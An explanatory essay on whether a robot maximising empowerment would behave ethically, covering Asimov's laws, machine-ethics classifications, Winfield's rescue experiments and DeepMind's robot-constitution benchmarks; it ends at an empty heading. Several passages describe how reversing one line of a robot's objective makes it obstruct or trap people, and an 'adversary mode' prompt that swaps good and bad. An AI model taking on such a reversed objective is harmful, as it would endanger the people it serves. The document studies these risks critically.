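# Whether a robot that maximises empowerment would behave ethically, and what "ethical" can mean for a robot

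## Empowerment and the proposal to put it in place of Asimov's laws

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can change what it will later perceive. More loosely, it measures how many different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about. In June 2017, Salge and Polani, two computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed empowerment as a general guide to robot behaviour. They argued in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot that keeps empowerment high, for itself and for the person it works with, would show much of the behaviour that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov meant to secure with his Three Laws of Robotics.

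The university publicised the paper in a statement of 30 June 2017, *Generic, situation-aware guidelines to help robots co-exist successfully alongside humans* (2017). In it, Daniel Polani said that much of the public debate is about how hard it is to rein robots in and keep them "ethical", a word he qualified with "in the most naive sense". He said the paper discusses ways of translating such requirements into the formal language of empowerment. He did not define the naive sense, but he probably meant behaviour that an ordinary observer would call decent (safe, protective, cooperative), whatever went on inside the robot.

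### What the Three Laws were for

Asimov first stated all three laws in the story "Runaround", which the magazine *Astounding* published in March 1942. The First Law had appeared alone in "Liar!" in May 1941, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Laws of Robotics*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by failing to act. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they would break the First. The Third requires it to preserve itself unless doing so would break either of the other two.

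Asimov did not claim that his laws were very original. Salge and Polani report that he thought the same rules govern the design of any tool, and that he wanted the laws to express three properties a tool needs: safety, compliance and robustness. A good power drill, for example, should not injure its user, should do what the user makes it do, and should not fall apart in the process. The laws put these requirements into words, and several of Asimov's stories have plots that depend on robots finding loopholes in the wording.

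Salge and Polani kept the aim of Asimov's laws but not the verbal rules, partly because they doubted that a robot could apply a word like "harm", whose meaning human lawyers still dispute. They wanted something a robot could compute from its own situation. It had to let the robot form goals in circumstances nobody had planned for and give it grounds for choosing between several actions that would all get the job done. It also had to improve on the kill switch, since stopping every motor is the wrong response when the robot is performing a vital function or when somebody will get hurt unless it moves. In the university's statement, Salge gave the example that many robots halt when they meet resistance, which is sensible unless the robot is blocking a person's escape route.

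### Keeping options open

The measure is twelve years older than the proposal. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, were looking for a single utility function (a way of scoring situations by how desirable they are) that would work for any creature or machine without a designer tuning it to each task. They noticed that many things animals and people strive for give them more options. More money lets a person do more things, higher status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and players of the board game Othello do well to seek positions that leave them many legal moves. They condensed the idea into a slogan: other things being equal, keep your options open.

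Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, later used a corkscrew to explain the appeal of empowerment. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open. They rely on a general preference for being prepared, a shortcut that replaces simulating a whole life with the corkscrew and another without it. The same shortcut would explain why people prefer being rich, healthy and free to being poor, sick and imprisoned. Salge and colleagues also hypothesised that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they maximised their empowerment when they have no specific goal, but conceded that the evidence for this was not conclusive.

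Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, another paper of 2005, explained why the simplest measure of all this, a count of available actions, fails. Different actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions. Whether two results differ also depends on who is observing. Someone who sees only the open book cannot tell whether the reader turned the page with the left hand or the right, but the reader can feel which hand moved. A neurosurgeon may know that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, while the patient never perceives the effect and so never learns of this power. The paper's definition therefore counts only differences that the agent itself can perceive.

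### The definition

At each time step t, the agent has a sensor reading S and chooses an action A. The action changes the state of the world, R, which produces the next sensor reading, and the loop repeats. Klyubin and colleagues treated the path from action to later reading as a communication channel in the sense of Claude Shannon's information theory. The agent is the sender, the same agent a little later is the receiver, and the choice of action is the message. A wall that stops the agent, or a gust of wind that pushes it about, degrades the channel.

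Mutual information is the amount that the later reading, S′, reveals on average about the action. One can compute it as a difference. Start with the uncertainty about the reading for somebody who does not know what the agent did, and subtract the uncertainty that remains for somebody who does know:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H stands for uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Mutual information depends on the agent's habits, however. An agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing, even if it could do a hundred other things. To capture what the agent *could* do, the definition takes whichever mix of actions makes the mutual information largest. Information theorists call that maximum the capacity of the channel, and for an agent's own actions and sensors it is the agent's empowerment:

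E(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | r)

Here r is the state of the world at the start, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the actions. Empowerment describes an agent's situation rather than its character, so the same robot has more empowerment in the middle of a room than stuck behind a sofa. Standard algorithms find the maximum when the numbers of actions and readings are finite.

Empowerment is easy to calculate in a grid of square cells where nothing happens by chance. Suppose a person on an open floor can step into any of four neighbouring cells or stay put, and perceives only where they are. They can reliably bring about five different outcomes, so their empowerment over one step is log2 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corridor, walls block the steps to left and right, which leaves three reachable cells and an empowerment of log2 3 = 1.58 bits. A person locked in a single cell has only one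 possible outcome, so their empowerment is log2 1 = 0 bits.

The corridor also shows how the maximisation keeps duplicate actions from adding to the score. The person still has five actions, but three of them (stay, push left, push right) now end in the same place. Someone choosing among the five at random would stay put 60 per cent of the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. It reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits when the actions are chosen so that each of the three cells comes up equally often.

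Empowerment falls when the results of a person's actions become less predictable. A person with two buttons, one for a red light and one for a green, has 1 bit of empowerment if the wiring is sound and they can see the lights. If the outcomes swap at random 10 per cent of the time, empowerment drops to 0.53 bits. With both buttons in equal use, somebody who has not seen which button was pressed has 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour of the light, and knowing the button still leaves 0.47 bits. At a swap rate of 50 per cent empowerment is zero, because the buttons have no bearing on which light comes on. At 100 per cent it is 1 bit again, because wiring that is always reversed is predictable. A robot that gets in a person's way at unpredictable moments therefore lowers that person's empowerment, even if it never blocks a route permanently.

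Because empowerment is measured on a logarithmic scale, going from two reachable cells to one lowers it by a whole bit, while going from 61 to 58 lowers it by 0.07 bits. An objective on this scale therefore gives much more weight to the loss of a few options when somebody has hardly any than when they have plenty.

The scale ignores the content of the outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues counted it as an advantage that the measure does not depend on what actions or states mean, because this makes it universal. A cell with a meal in it and an empty cell count the same unless the meal opens up further outcomes within the period considered. The researchers also suggested treating death as a state in which every action has the same effect, which gives it a score of zero. The self-preserving behaviour of empowered robots depends on this. But in the little world of cells, the locked-in person also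 scores zero, so the measure alone does not distinguish being imprisoned from being dead.

Empowerment counts only the outcomes that an agent's sensors can distinguish. In one of the 2005 experiments, the agent could push a box around the grid. When its sensor reported both its own position and the box's, its five-step empowerment rose from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits near it, because the agent could now leave the box in different places. When the sensor omitted the box, the value was 5.93 everywhere. Salge and Polani note that, for a robot that protects a person's empowerment, the way an engineer models human senses determines which human capacities the robot will protect. If the model contains only the person's position, the robot will protect only their freedom of movement.

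### The horizon and the forward model

Calculating empowerment requires choosing a horizon, which is the number of steps in the action sequences whose results the robot compares. On the open grid, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. Klyubin and colleagues also computed empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten walled maze. The two worlds compare as follows.

| Steps ahead | Cells within reach, open grid | Bits, open grid | Bits, maze (worst to best cell) |
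|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 1.00 to 2.32 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 1.58 to 3.70 |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 | 3.46 to 5.52 |
| 10 | 221 | 7.79 | 4.50 to 6.41 |

Over one step, the best cell in the maze offers as many options as open ground. Over five steps, the walls make a difference. An agent can reach 46 cells from the best cell and 11 from the worst, counting the starting cell. Over longer horizons, the cells with high empowerment were roughly those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, though nobody had programmed in this information about the layout.

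The calculation ignores anything beyond the horizon. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe the horizon as the measure's foresight. An object that the agent could manipulate makes the value jump when it comes within range, but has no effect before that. Salge and Polani expect a robot with a short horizon to stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit. They do not expect it to accept a small restriction now for greater freedom later, as environmental laws require, unless it has a far longer horizon.

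Looking more steps ahead takes much more computation. With five actions there are 25 sequences of two steps and nearly ten million of ten steps, and real robots have far more than five actions. In *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, a November 2017 interview in Quanta Magazine, Salge said that he and his colleagues were still working with a computer game mainly because it was too hard to compute the capacities of a robot and a human far into the future in surroundings as rich as the real world. One approximation discards sequences that add little, another tries only a sample of them, and others use neural networks.

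The standard calculation also simplifies by comparing sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance and carries out without reacting to what happens. A person crossing a crowded room adjusts at every step, and so has options that no fixed sequence would reveal. Salge and Polani acknowledge this gap and suggest that later versions should let the imagined agent react as it goes.

The robot also needs a forward model, which predicts what each possible action would lead to. Formally, the model gives the probability of each possible next sensor reading, given the current reading and the action. To compute its own empowerment, the robot does not have to know where everything in the building is or how it works, only how its actions will affect its perceptions. Computing a person's empowerment requires more, because the robot has to recognise the person and have some model of what that person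 can do and perceive.

An engineer can supply the model, or the robot can learn it. Either way, the robot acts on an estimate of empowerment that is only as good as its predictions. If the robot cannot predict what an action will do, the calculation discounts that action, as it does the faulty buttons, whether the world is erratic or the robot has not learnt enough. Salge and Polani infer that a robot which learns on the job may at first avoid complicated, unfamiliar things, including other agents. They suggest that such a robot would need a suitably organised period of socialisation before anybody could be confident that it is safe.

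### Wanting the option without using it

A robot that maximises empowerment predicts the situation each available action would lead to, calculates the empowerment of that situation, and takes the action with the highest score, or the highest average score if the outcome is uncertain. It uses the ideal mix of actions in the formula only to calculate these scores and does not carry those actions out. In principle, the robot could score every situation in its world and plan a route to the best one, but this is feasible only in small worlds.

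Salge and Polani illustrate the difference with a cliff. A robot may prefer to stand where it could jump off, because jumping leads to an outcome it could not otherwise reach. It will not jump if the fall would break it or leave it with a long climb back, because its empowerment at the bottom would be low. This works only if the forward model correctly predicts what happens at the edge. If the ground is slippery or the robot's steps are imprecise, the risk of an accidental fall lowers its empowerment near the edge, so it keeps a little way back. This would look prudent to an ordinary observer, although it requires no specific rule about cliffs.

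Salge and Polani cite earlier work by Jung and colleagues in which maximising empowerment was enough to balance a pendulum, then a double pendulum, and to keep a bicycle stable. Upright positions combine the most control with the most predictability, so the program kept to them without being given staying upright as a goal.

Maximising empowerment does not by itself make a robot useful, because it prepares the robot to do many things without giving it a reason to do any particular one. Klyubin and colleagues proposed it as a rule of thumb for an agent that does not know what else to do, and the 2017 paper likewise allows an engineer to combine it with rewards for a specific task.

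### Von Foerster's maxim

Salge and Polani cite Heinz von Foerster as one of the forerunners of their idea. He was a Viennese physicist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Von Foerster ended *On Constructing a Reality* (1973), a lecture to researchers in environmental design, with his version of the idea, which he called the ethical imperative: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices."

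Von Foerster's lecture was mostly about perception, and he claimed that organisms construct the reality they perceive. Near the end he turned to responsibility. He argued that people who decide for themselves how to act are responsible for what they do, and that anyone who accepts that others are autonomous too can no longer regard themselves as the centre of the world. He then stated the imperative without arguing for it or saying whose choices should increase or how to count them.

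Von Foerster (1991), in *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, distinguished moral codes, in which a detached observer tells other people "Thou shalt", from ethics, in which a participant can say only "I shall". He therefore changed the wording of his principle, and the version he preferred in *Anthology of Principles Propositions Theorems Roadsigns Definitions Postulates Aphorisms etc* (von Foerster, 1995) begins "I always act". Salge and Polani also quote a first-person version. But by von Foerster's own distinction, an objective that an engineer installs in a robot looks more like a "Thou shalt".

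Von Foerster may also have meant something different by "choices" from what empowerment measures. *happy 105th birthday heinz* (2016), a tribute on the website of the designer and cybernetician Paul Pangaro, explains that von Foerster had in mind alternatives that are viable and appropriate in the circumstances, not just more arbitrary ones. The formula for empowerment doesn't test whether outcomes are appropriate, so two doors into two empty cupboards count as two outcomes if the agent can tell the cupboards apart.

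### What Salge and Polani did not claim

The title of the 2017 paper presents empowerment as a replacement for the Three Laws, but Salge and Polani write that they expect to reproduce only the intuitions that make people agree with the laws, not the exact behaviour the laws prescribe. Their robot considers three quantities, each roughly corresponding to one of the laws: its own empowerment, the person's empowerment, and the person's influence on what the robot perceives. They call these quantities heuristics and their simulations proof-of-principle scenarios, and they state that they are not offering "a complete and sufficient account for ethical robot behavior".

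In the same passage they describe safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main mission. Someone else gives the robot that mission, and empowerment influences how the robot carries it out. The proposal includes no test of whether the mission is ethical. A robot with an unethical mission could do well on all three heuristics by staying in working order, not obstructing its owner and responding reliably to the owner's every move.

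## What "ethical" can mean when said of a robot

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole in the floor that they have not noticed, and a robot rolls into their path so that they have to stop. Someone who calls this robot ethical may mean one of several things. They may only mean that they approve of what it did, which is roughly Polani's naive sense. They may mean that engineers built it to avoid bad outcomes. They may mean, more strongly, that it represents and weighs moral considerations. Or they may mean that it is answerable for what it does, and would have deserved blame for letting the person fall.

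A robot that maximises the person's empowerment, rather than its own, would probably block the path as well. In the grid world, everything a person does at the bottom of the hole has the same result, so they have 0 bits of empowerment. If the robot stops them at the edge, they can still stay put or step in three directions, which gives them four outcomes, or 2 bits. Blocking them therefore scores higher if the robot predicts that they will walk into the hole. If it predicts that they have seen the hole and will walk round it, blocking them lowers their empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2, because falling in counts as one of the five outcomes open to them.

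The empowerment calculation has no term for harm, duty or the value of a life. Whether that matters depends on which kind of ethical robot someone has in mind.

### Moor's four kinds of agent

The philosopher James Moor proposed the classification that most writers on machine ethics use in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). The roboticist Alan Winfield summarises it in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). An ethical impact agent is any machine whose consequences people can evaluate morally. Winfield's example is a knife, which can chop food or kill. An implicit ethical agent is designed to avoid bad effects, like a blunt plastic airline knife or a robot that stops when a person walks in front of it. An explicit ethical agent can reason about ethics. A full ethical agent can make moral judgements and justify them, and the only known examples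 are adult humans of sound mind. Winfield says that getting from impact to implicit is fairly easy, getting to explicit is much harder, and the gap between explicit and full agents is huge.

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, the computer scientists Dennis and Fisher (2024) define some of the categories differently. They say an explicit agent has to consider questions of right and wrong as part of making its decision, and a full moral agent has to be able to decide its own criteria for right and wrong. These definitions are harder to meet. A robot that compares the predicted consequences of its actions might count as reasoning about ethics in a loose sense without considering any question of right and wrong.

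Immanuel Kant drew an older distinction, based on motives rather than capacities. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he described a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty, but not from duty, since he would cheat if cheating paid. Kant likewise concluded that when kind people help others because they enjoy it, their help has no moral worth in his sense. The robot at the hole does what a duty of rescue requires. To act from duty, it would also have to recognise that it ought to stop the person, and stop them for that reason. A full ethical agent in Moor's sense could do this but need not, since people with all the capacities for moral judgement often act from self-interest.

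### Winfield's robots and the hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu tested the rescue in a laboratory, with a second robot standing in for the human. *Towards an ethical robot* (2014) reported that a robot which predicts the consequences of its own and others' actions can sometimes put its own safety at risk to protect another. The robot made these predictions with a "consequence engine", an internal simulator containing a model of the robot and its surroundings. The engine could simulate about 30 possible next actions every half second, according to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*. The ordinary controller steered the robot, while the engine ran in parallel and vetoed actions it rated as bad.

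Winfield explained one such case to the electronics magazine Elektor. The rescuing robot, A, has its own destination when it senses that the stand-in, H, is heading for the hole. The simulations predict that moving ahead to the left will take A to its destination and moving ahead to the right will block H's path. An "ethical rule" then ranks saving H above everything else, including A's own well-being, so A goes right.

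The robot did much worse when two stand-ins headed for the hole at once. New Scientist reported in September 2014 that it saved one of them in some trials and both in a few, but in 14 of 33 trials it wavered for so long that both fell in. In the blog post *On internal models, part 2*, Winfield (2014) showed a run of this kind and wondered whether it was the first experimental test of a robot facing an ethical dilemma. The wavering probably came from how the robot chose its actions, though a spectator could easily have taken it for agonising. The robot restarted its evaluation every half second, and the rule did not commit it to a rescue it had begun, so a slight change in the two positions could send it back the other way.

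Winfield and his colleagues set out to test the consequence engine and found that they had built what he called a minimally ethical robot, which appeared to implement Asimov's First and Third Laws. He did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense. A year later he reported the view of the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who had read the paper. She thought that any plausible moral theory must take some account of consequences, so one could say that the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, but one could not infer that it can choose the right action all things considered.

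Winfield wrote on Robohub that the robot is an "ethical zombie" because hard-coded rules determine its choices and it cannot justify them afterwards. He still classed it as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's scheme, because it simulates its possible actions, evaluates their consequences and uses ethical rules to choose an action.

The second half is open to doubt. The robot computes where two machines will end up relative to a hole, and the engineers regard one of those positions as harm and the rule about it as ethical. The best argument on Winfield's side is that the rule is a separate part of the program, which somebody can find, read and check. Dennis and Fisher describe such a check on a very similar system, in which a robot can intercept a person who is moving towards danger. A program called a governor ranked the robot's possible tasks by Asimov's laws. They used software to check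 every way in which each law could rank two or three tasks. Whenever the governor chose a task that violated the Third Law, every alternative violated the First or the Second.

Such a proof shows that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules are good. Dennis and Fisher's example is a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. Its program applied the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers valued people's safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because the lights used electricity. During a fire at night, people needed the lights to leave, so the bad effect of using electricity became a means to their escape, and the program rejected the evacuation. This system came much closer to explicit moral reasoning than Winfield's did, but it would have left people in a burning building.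 A robot maximising the occupants' empowerment would not apply the doctrine, and would presumably have switched on the lights.

### Reversing the objective

Winfield later used his own method to challenge the idea of ethical robots. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) describes an experiment based on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. The experiment used two 60-centimetre-tall humanoid Nao robots in an arena with two floor positions that served as buttons. One robot played a human who did not know which button was correct, and the other played an assistant who did. About once a second, the assistant worked out which button the "human" was approaching and simulated five actions it could take: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It assumed that the human would always follow its pointing.

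The assistant scored each simulated outcome by somebody's final distance d, in metres, from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Someone who ends up on the wrong button gets a value of 0.08, someone 25 centimetres away gets 0.5, and someone a metre away gets almost 1. The program calculated this value for both the human and the assistant. Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* gives the three ways they then turned the two values into the score that the assistant maximised.

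| Version of the assistant | Score | Behaviour in the arena |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the human's value | points out the correct button if the human heads for the wrong one, and otherwise does nothing |
| Competitive | the assistant's own value | walks to the correct button itself, whatever the human does, and may block the way |
| Aggressive | minus the human's value | points to the wrong button if the human heads for the correct one, and otherwise does nothing |

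The three programs differed in a single line. Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is hardly surprising, because helping and hurting people both require knowledge of what is good and bad for them. In 2016 they still advocated ethical robots, provided that laws governed their use. By 2018 they seriously doubted that it was wise to build ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. A manufacturer could insert subtly exploitative behaviour, a user or technician could choose the wrong settings, and a hacker could turn a fleet of cars into weapons. Encrypting the rules, or making the robot authenticate them with a secure server, would not stop the most determined attackers.

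They concede that people can also hack robots without ethical rules, but argue that a robot whose behaviour depends on a few explicit rules is easier to turn into a weapon. The experiment shows that someone with access could make the helpful robot harmful by changing very little code, but it does not test their argument, since nobody attacked the robots.

An empowerment objective is at least as easy to reverse. In one demonstration that Salge and Polani describe, a program acts on the sum of different kinds of empowerment. An engineer who puts weights on the terms can make the robot selfish by setting the weight on human empowerment to zero, or hostile by making it negative. The robot would need no new knowledge, because a forward model that helps it prevent falls is just as useful for causing them. Since empowerment cannot go below 0 bits, the hostile robot would do best when a person is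 locked in or dead. It would gain most from taking away the last options of people who are already nearly helpless, because the logarithmic scale gives those options so much weight. Where it could not trap someone, it could reduce their empowerment by getting in their way at random.

The reversed robot would still be incapable of some kinds of malice. It would be useless at the shell game because it doesn't know which button the person hopes to press. To the robot, both buttons are just places the person can reach, unless the prize money would open up further options within the horizon. For the same reason, the well-meaning version would not point out the correct button. A goal-agnostic objective, which works without any knowledge of what the person wants, gives an attacker less material for deceiving people than a detailed model of their preferences would. An attacker could still confine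 or injure somebody without such a model.

If, as Winfield applies Moor's categories, a robot is an explicit ethical agent because it simulates consequences and chooses by a rule about them, then the aggressive assistant is one too. "Explicit" then describes what a machine can do, not whether it does good.

### Moral dispositions that a robot acquires

If a robot's ethics is one line that anybody can edit, perhaps the robot should acquire its values less superficially. In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) proposed that robots should develop morality from their own bodily experience, somewhat as children do. Like Salge and Polani, they rejected Asimov-style laws, which require a robot to understand the rules fully, reason perfectly about their consequences and always perceive its situation accurately.

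Balkenius and colleagues' design starts with internal values that depend on the robot's "physiology", a set of essential variables and simulated hormones, so that some things are good or bad for the robot itself. The robot then develops through contact with other agents, learning from their emotional reactions, working out who caused what, anticipating the consequences of actions and inferring other agents' goals. Balkenius and colleagues describe emotions using four basic quantities. Hope and fear are expectations of something good or bad, while frustration and relief follow when the expected thing does not happen. They treat pride and shame as the social counterparts of hope and fear, expectations of praise or blame.

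In their test case, the robot sees one agent hit another, who cries out in pain. The robot should connect the cry with the blow and hold the first agent responsible. It should then respond with something like anger or compassion, which moves it to protest or intervene. At the hole, such a robot would stop the person because it had come to fear what happens to people who fall.

This gives the robot a reason to act that has more to do with the victim than an empowerment score does. Salge and Polani write that a robot protecting human empowerment needs a perspective one could loosely call "proto-empathetic", since it has to calculate what a creature with human senses and limbs can do in the world. But the robot uses that perspective only to count outcomes. A cry of pain doesn't change the total unless whatever caused it also reduced what the person can do.

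Quanta Magazine called Salge and Polani's approach "bottom-up", in contrast to top-down philosophical definitions of right behaviour. The label can mislead because in machine ethics, as Dennis and Fisher use the term, a bottom-up system learns ethical behaviour from data, which is closer to what Balkenius and colleagues want. A robot that maximises empowerment may learn how the world works, but its designers decide in advance what it will treat as valuable.

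In *What if*, Rolf and Crook favour learning values from people for robots that can set themselves new goals, because no designer could write rules for every situation such a robot will get into. A household robot that has never been outdoors may have no concept of property, and if its owner sends it to a cash machine that it cannot operate, it may see nothing wrong with stealing the money. Rolf and Crook would have the robot learn from the approval and disapproval of the people around it, so that it becomes "ethical" by their standards. They accept the drawback that it might then share human failings, and cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which ordinary people gave others what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. A robot that depends on social approval could also harm people if those around it approved. The empowerment robot at least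 avoids this problem, because its score doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

A well-brought-up robot would not satisfy Kant either. If it stops the person at the hole out of fear or compassion, it resembles people who help because they like helping, and Kant thought such help had no moral worth. Many philosophers think he was wrong about this, and for them Balkenius and colleagues' design is a better candidate for moral agency than any design with a hard-coded rule. They would still want to know whether having a simulated hormone level amounts to feeling anything.

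### Whether to call machines moral agents at all

Some critics think that building moral machines is a mistake. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the reasons that machine ethicists give for building them and found none convincing. These include preventing harm, earning public trust, stopping people from using robots immorally, reasoning better than humans do and learning more about human morality. Preventing harm, for example, calls for safe machines, and an engineer can make a machine safe without giving it moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that the burden of proof lies with the machine ethicists, and that companies should stop developing moral machines for sale until somebody meets it.

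Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, objects more to how treating robots as responsible affects people. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that nobody should describe robots as persons or give them moral or legal responsibility, because people own robots and determine their goals, either directly or by specifying how the robots acquire their intelligence. The second case includes robots that learn, so on her view an upbringing like the one Balkenius and colleagues propose would not make the robot answerable. Treating it as answerable would let its builders escape responsibility. Bryson also helped write the British "Principles of Robotics" (2011), which Vanderelst and Winfield cite when they write that robots are tools and that responsibility for their behaviour must always lie with human beings.

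In *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins that, on balance, there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly, because robots are entering social settings where they will need moral skills. Safety alone is not enough to guide a driverless car, for example, because "be safe" does not determine what the car should do when it cannot avoid every collision.

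Much of the dispute disappears if one distinguishes Moor's explicit agents from his full ones. Dennis and Fisher build explicitly ethical systems, and they hold that because these are not full moral agents, developers and deployers must make sure the reasoning is sound. Bryson could accept that without changing her view of responsibility. The remaining worry is that a company advertising an "ethical robot" may mean an implicit or explicit agent, while its customers take it to mean a full one.

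Salge and Polani take a cautious position in this argument. They do not claim that their robot is a moral agent, and they write that their approach is very much in line with the "Principles of Robotics" and its idea of robots as servants and companions.

### How people judge what robots do

Polani's naive sense of "ethical" is a claim about observers, so experiments can test it. The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues were the first to compare people's moral judgements about humans and robots, in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015). They asked 316 people online about a runaway train in a mine. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, could divert it so that it killed one miner instead of four. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the human, and they blamed the robot more for doing nothing.

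The first of these results has not held up well. Malle and colleagues returned to the question in *People's Judgments of Humans and Robots in a Classic Moral Dilemma* (2025), with thirteen studies and more than 7,000 participants, some of them in Japan. People applied broadly similar norms to humans and robots. The difference in blame remained only for inaction. Participants blamed a human who refrained from sacrificing one person less than they blamed a robot that did the same. Malle and colleagues suggest that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice but not with a machine in the same position, though they call their evidence for this explanation mixed.

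The train dilemma is harder than the one at the hole, where nobody has to die. If people's judgements follow the same pattern at the hole, they will judge a robot harshly for standing by. This would be a problem for an empowerment robot with a short horizon, which does nothing about a danger until it is only a few steps away.

Other research suggests that people's approval of a moral evaluation does not depend on their believing that a human wrote it. In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by the language model GPT-4 without revealing which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy they seemed. However, the participants judged only short texts, and a robot that moves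 among people gives them much more to object to.

None of these studies tested an empowerment-driven robot. Researchers have had people work with empowerment-based assistants, but they measured how well the assistants helped with a task, not whether users found them morally decent. Observers would plausibly approve of such a robot's behaviour at the hole, but that is only a guess. Nobody knows whether they would approve less once they learnt that the robot had been counting reachable outcomes.

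### Rules in English after all

In 2017, Salge and Polani ruled out another way to get decent behaviour from a robot, which is to tell it what counts as decent. They concluded that the robots of the day could not follow directives such as "protect human life", because they understood very little of what words mean. Robots also perceive the world so differently from people that it was doubtful whether the two could share a language at all. Most roboticists probably agreed. When somebody asked a group of them in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws, they objected that "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?"

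Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) quote that remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* to show how much has changed. Large language models can now read a list of rules, which the researchers call a constitution, and check whether an instruction to a robot violates it. To measure how well this works, the researchers built the ASIMOV Benchmark from photographs of homes and offices, injury reports from American hospitals, and invented dilemmas. The model has to decide whether an instruction is undesirable, such as one to place a finger under a particular object in a picture, and its score is the percentage of its answers that match human judgements.

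*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a companion paper, draws its questions from fiction. A language model recalled the decisions of robots and computers in 824 works, mostly science-fiction films, series and novels, and wrote 9,056 questions about them with alternative answers. In one, a computer modelled on HAL 9000, from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, must decide whether to let an astronaut back into the spacecraft. The fictional machines' choices agreed with human judgement in only 21.2 per cent of cases.

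Both papers also report an adversary mode, in which the prompt instructs the model to swap good and bad but still obey any constitution. The figures below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced several times.

| Rules given to the model | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
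| Three Laws, amended once by a language model | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 85.8% | 81.4% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The best constitution on the ASIMOV Benchmark, another set of 128 generated rules, averaged 84.3 per cent over the two modes. In normal mode, it beat the model without rules by only about four points, 87.7 per cent to 83.6. A constitution mostly adds protection against a model that somebody has corrupted, and the longest constitutions, at some 300,000 characters, protect best. This is relevant to Vanderelst and Winfield's worry, because a reversed sign in a model's general sense of good and bad does much less damage if the model still has to obey a long list of specific rules. However, an attacker who can edit the list can get round this protection.

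The headline figure of 95.8 per cent covers only the 189 of 264 answers on which three human labellers agreed completely, so it leaves out the harder cases. The model without rules also had to answer a vaguer question, whether an answer was desirable, while the others only had to say whether it violated the constitution. A language model wrote the scenarios, from memory of famous stories. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge all of this. Still, a model with Asimov's own laws in its prompt judged most of the cases as people did, which Salge and Polani had thought out of reach.

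Their point about ambiguity has held up better. When Sermanet and colleagues tested a model as a "constitution officer" that watched a table through a camera, it correctly objected to using a knife on somebody's hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, because its constitution protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg, because it classed the egg as a living thing. The researchers attributed the banana objection to a lack of common sense, but considered the egg a moral question on which people disagree. The language model also derived a rule from the play *R.U.R.* that prohibited violence towards humans "unless in immediate self-defense", and an automatic review had to remove this loophole.

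A constitution also does not help a robot predict what will happen. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot ordered to deliver the cake on its back to somebody, when the "cake" is really a bomb. No constitution can help if the robot has only the words of the order. In the hole scenario, "do not let a human come to harm" is useful only if the robot has noticed the hole and predicted where the person will step. Winfield's robot used a simulator for this, and the empowerment robot uses its forward model. Most questions in the two benchmarks supply the situation in words or pictures, so a high score shows that a model can recognise a bad action from a description, but shows much less about whether a robot could foresee one in time.

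So the 2017 argument is no longer a good reason to avoid rules in language. It is still a reason to want a measure that the robot can compute from its surroundings when nobody has described them. But rules can state requirements that seem hard to express in bits, such as those in one of the generated constitutions to respect people's privacy and property and to obtain consent before acting.

### Where the empowerment robot belongs

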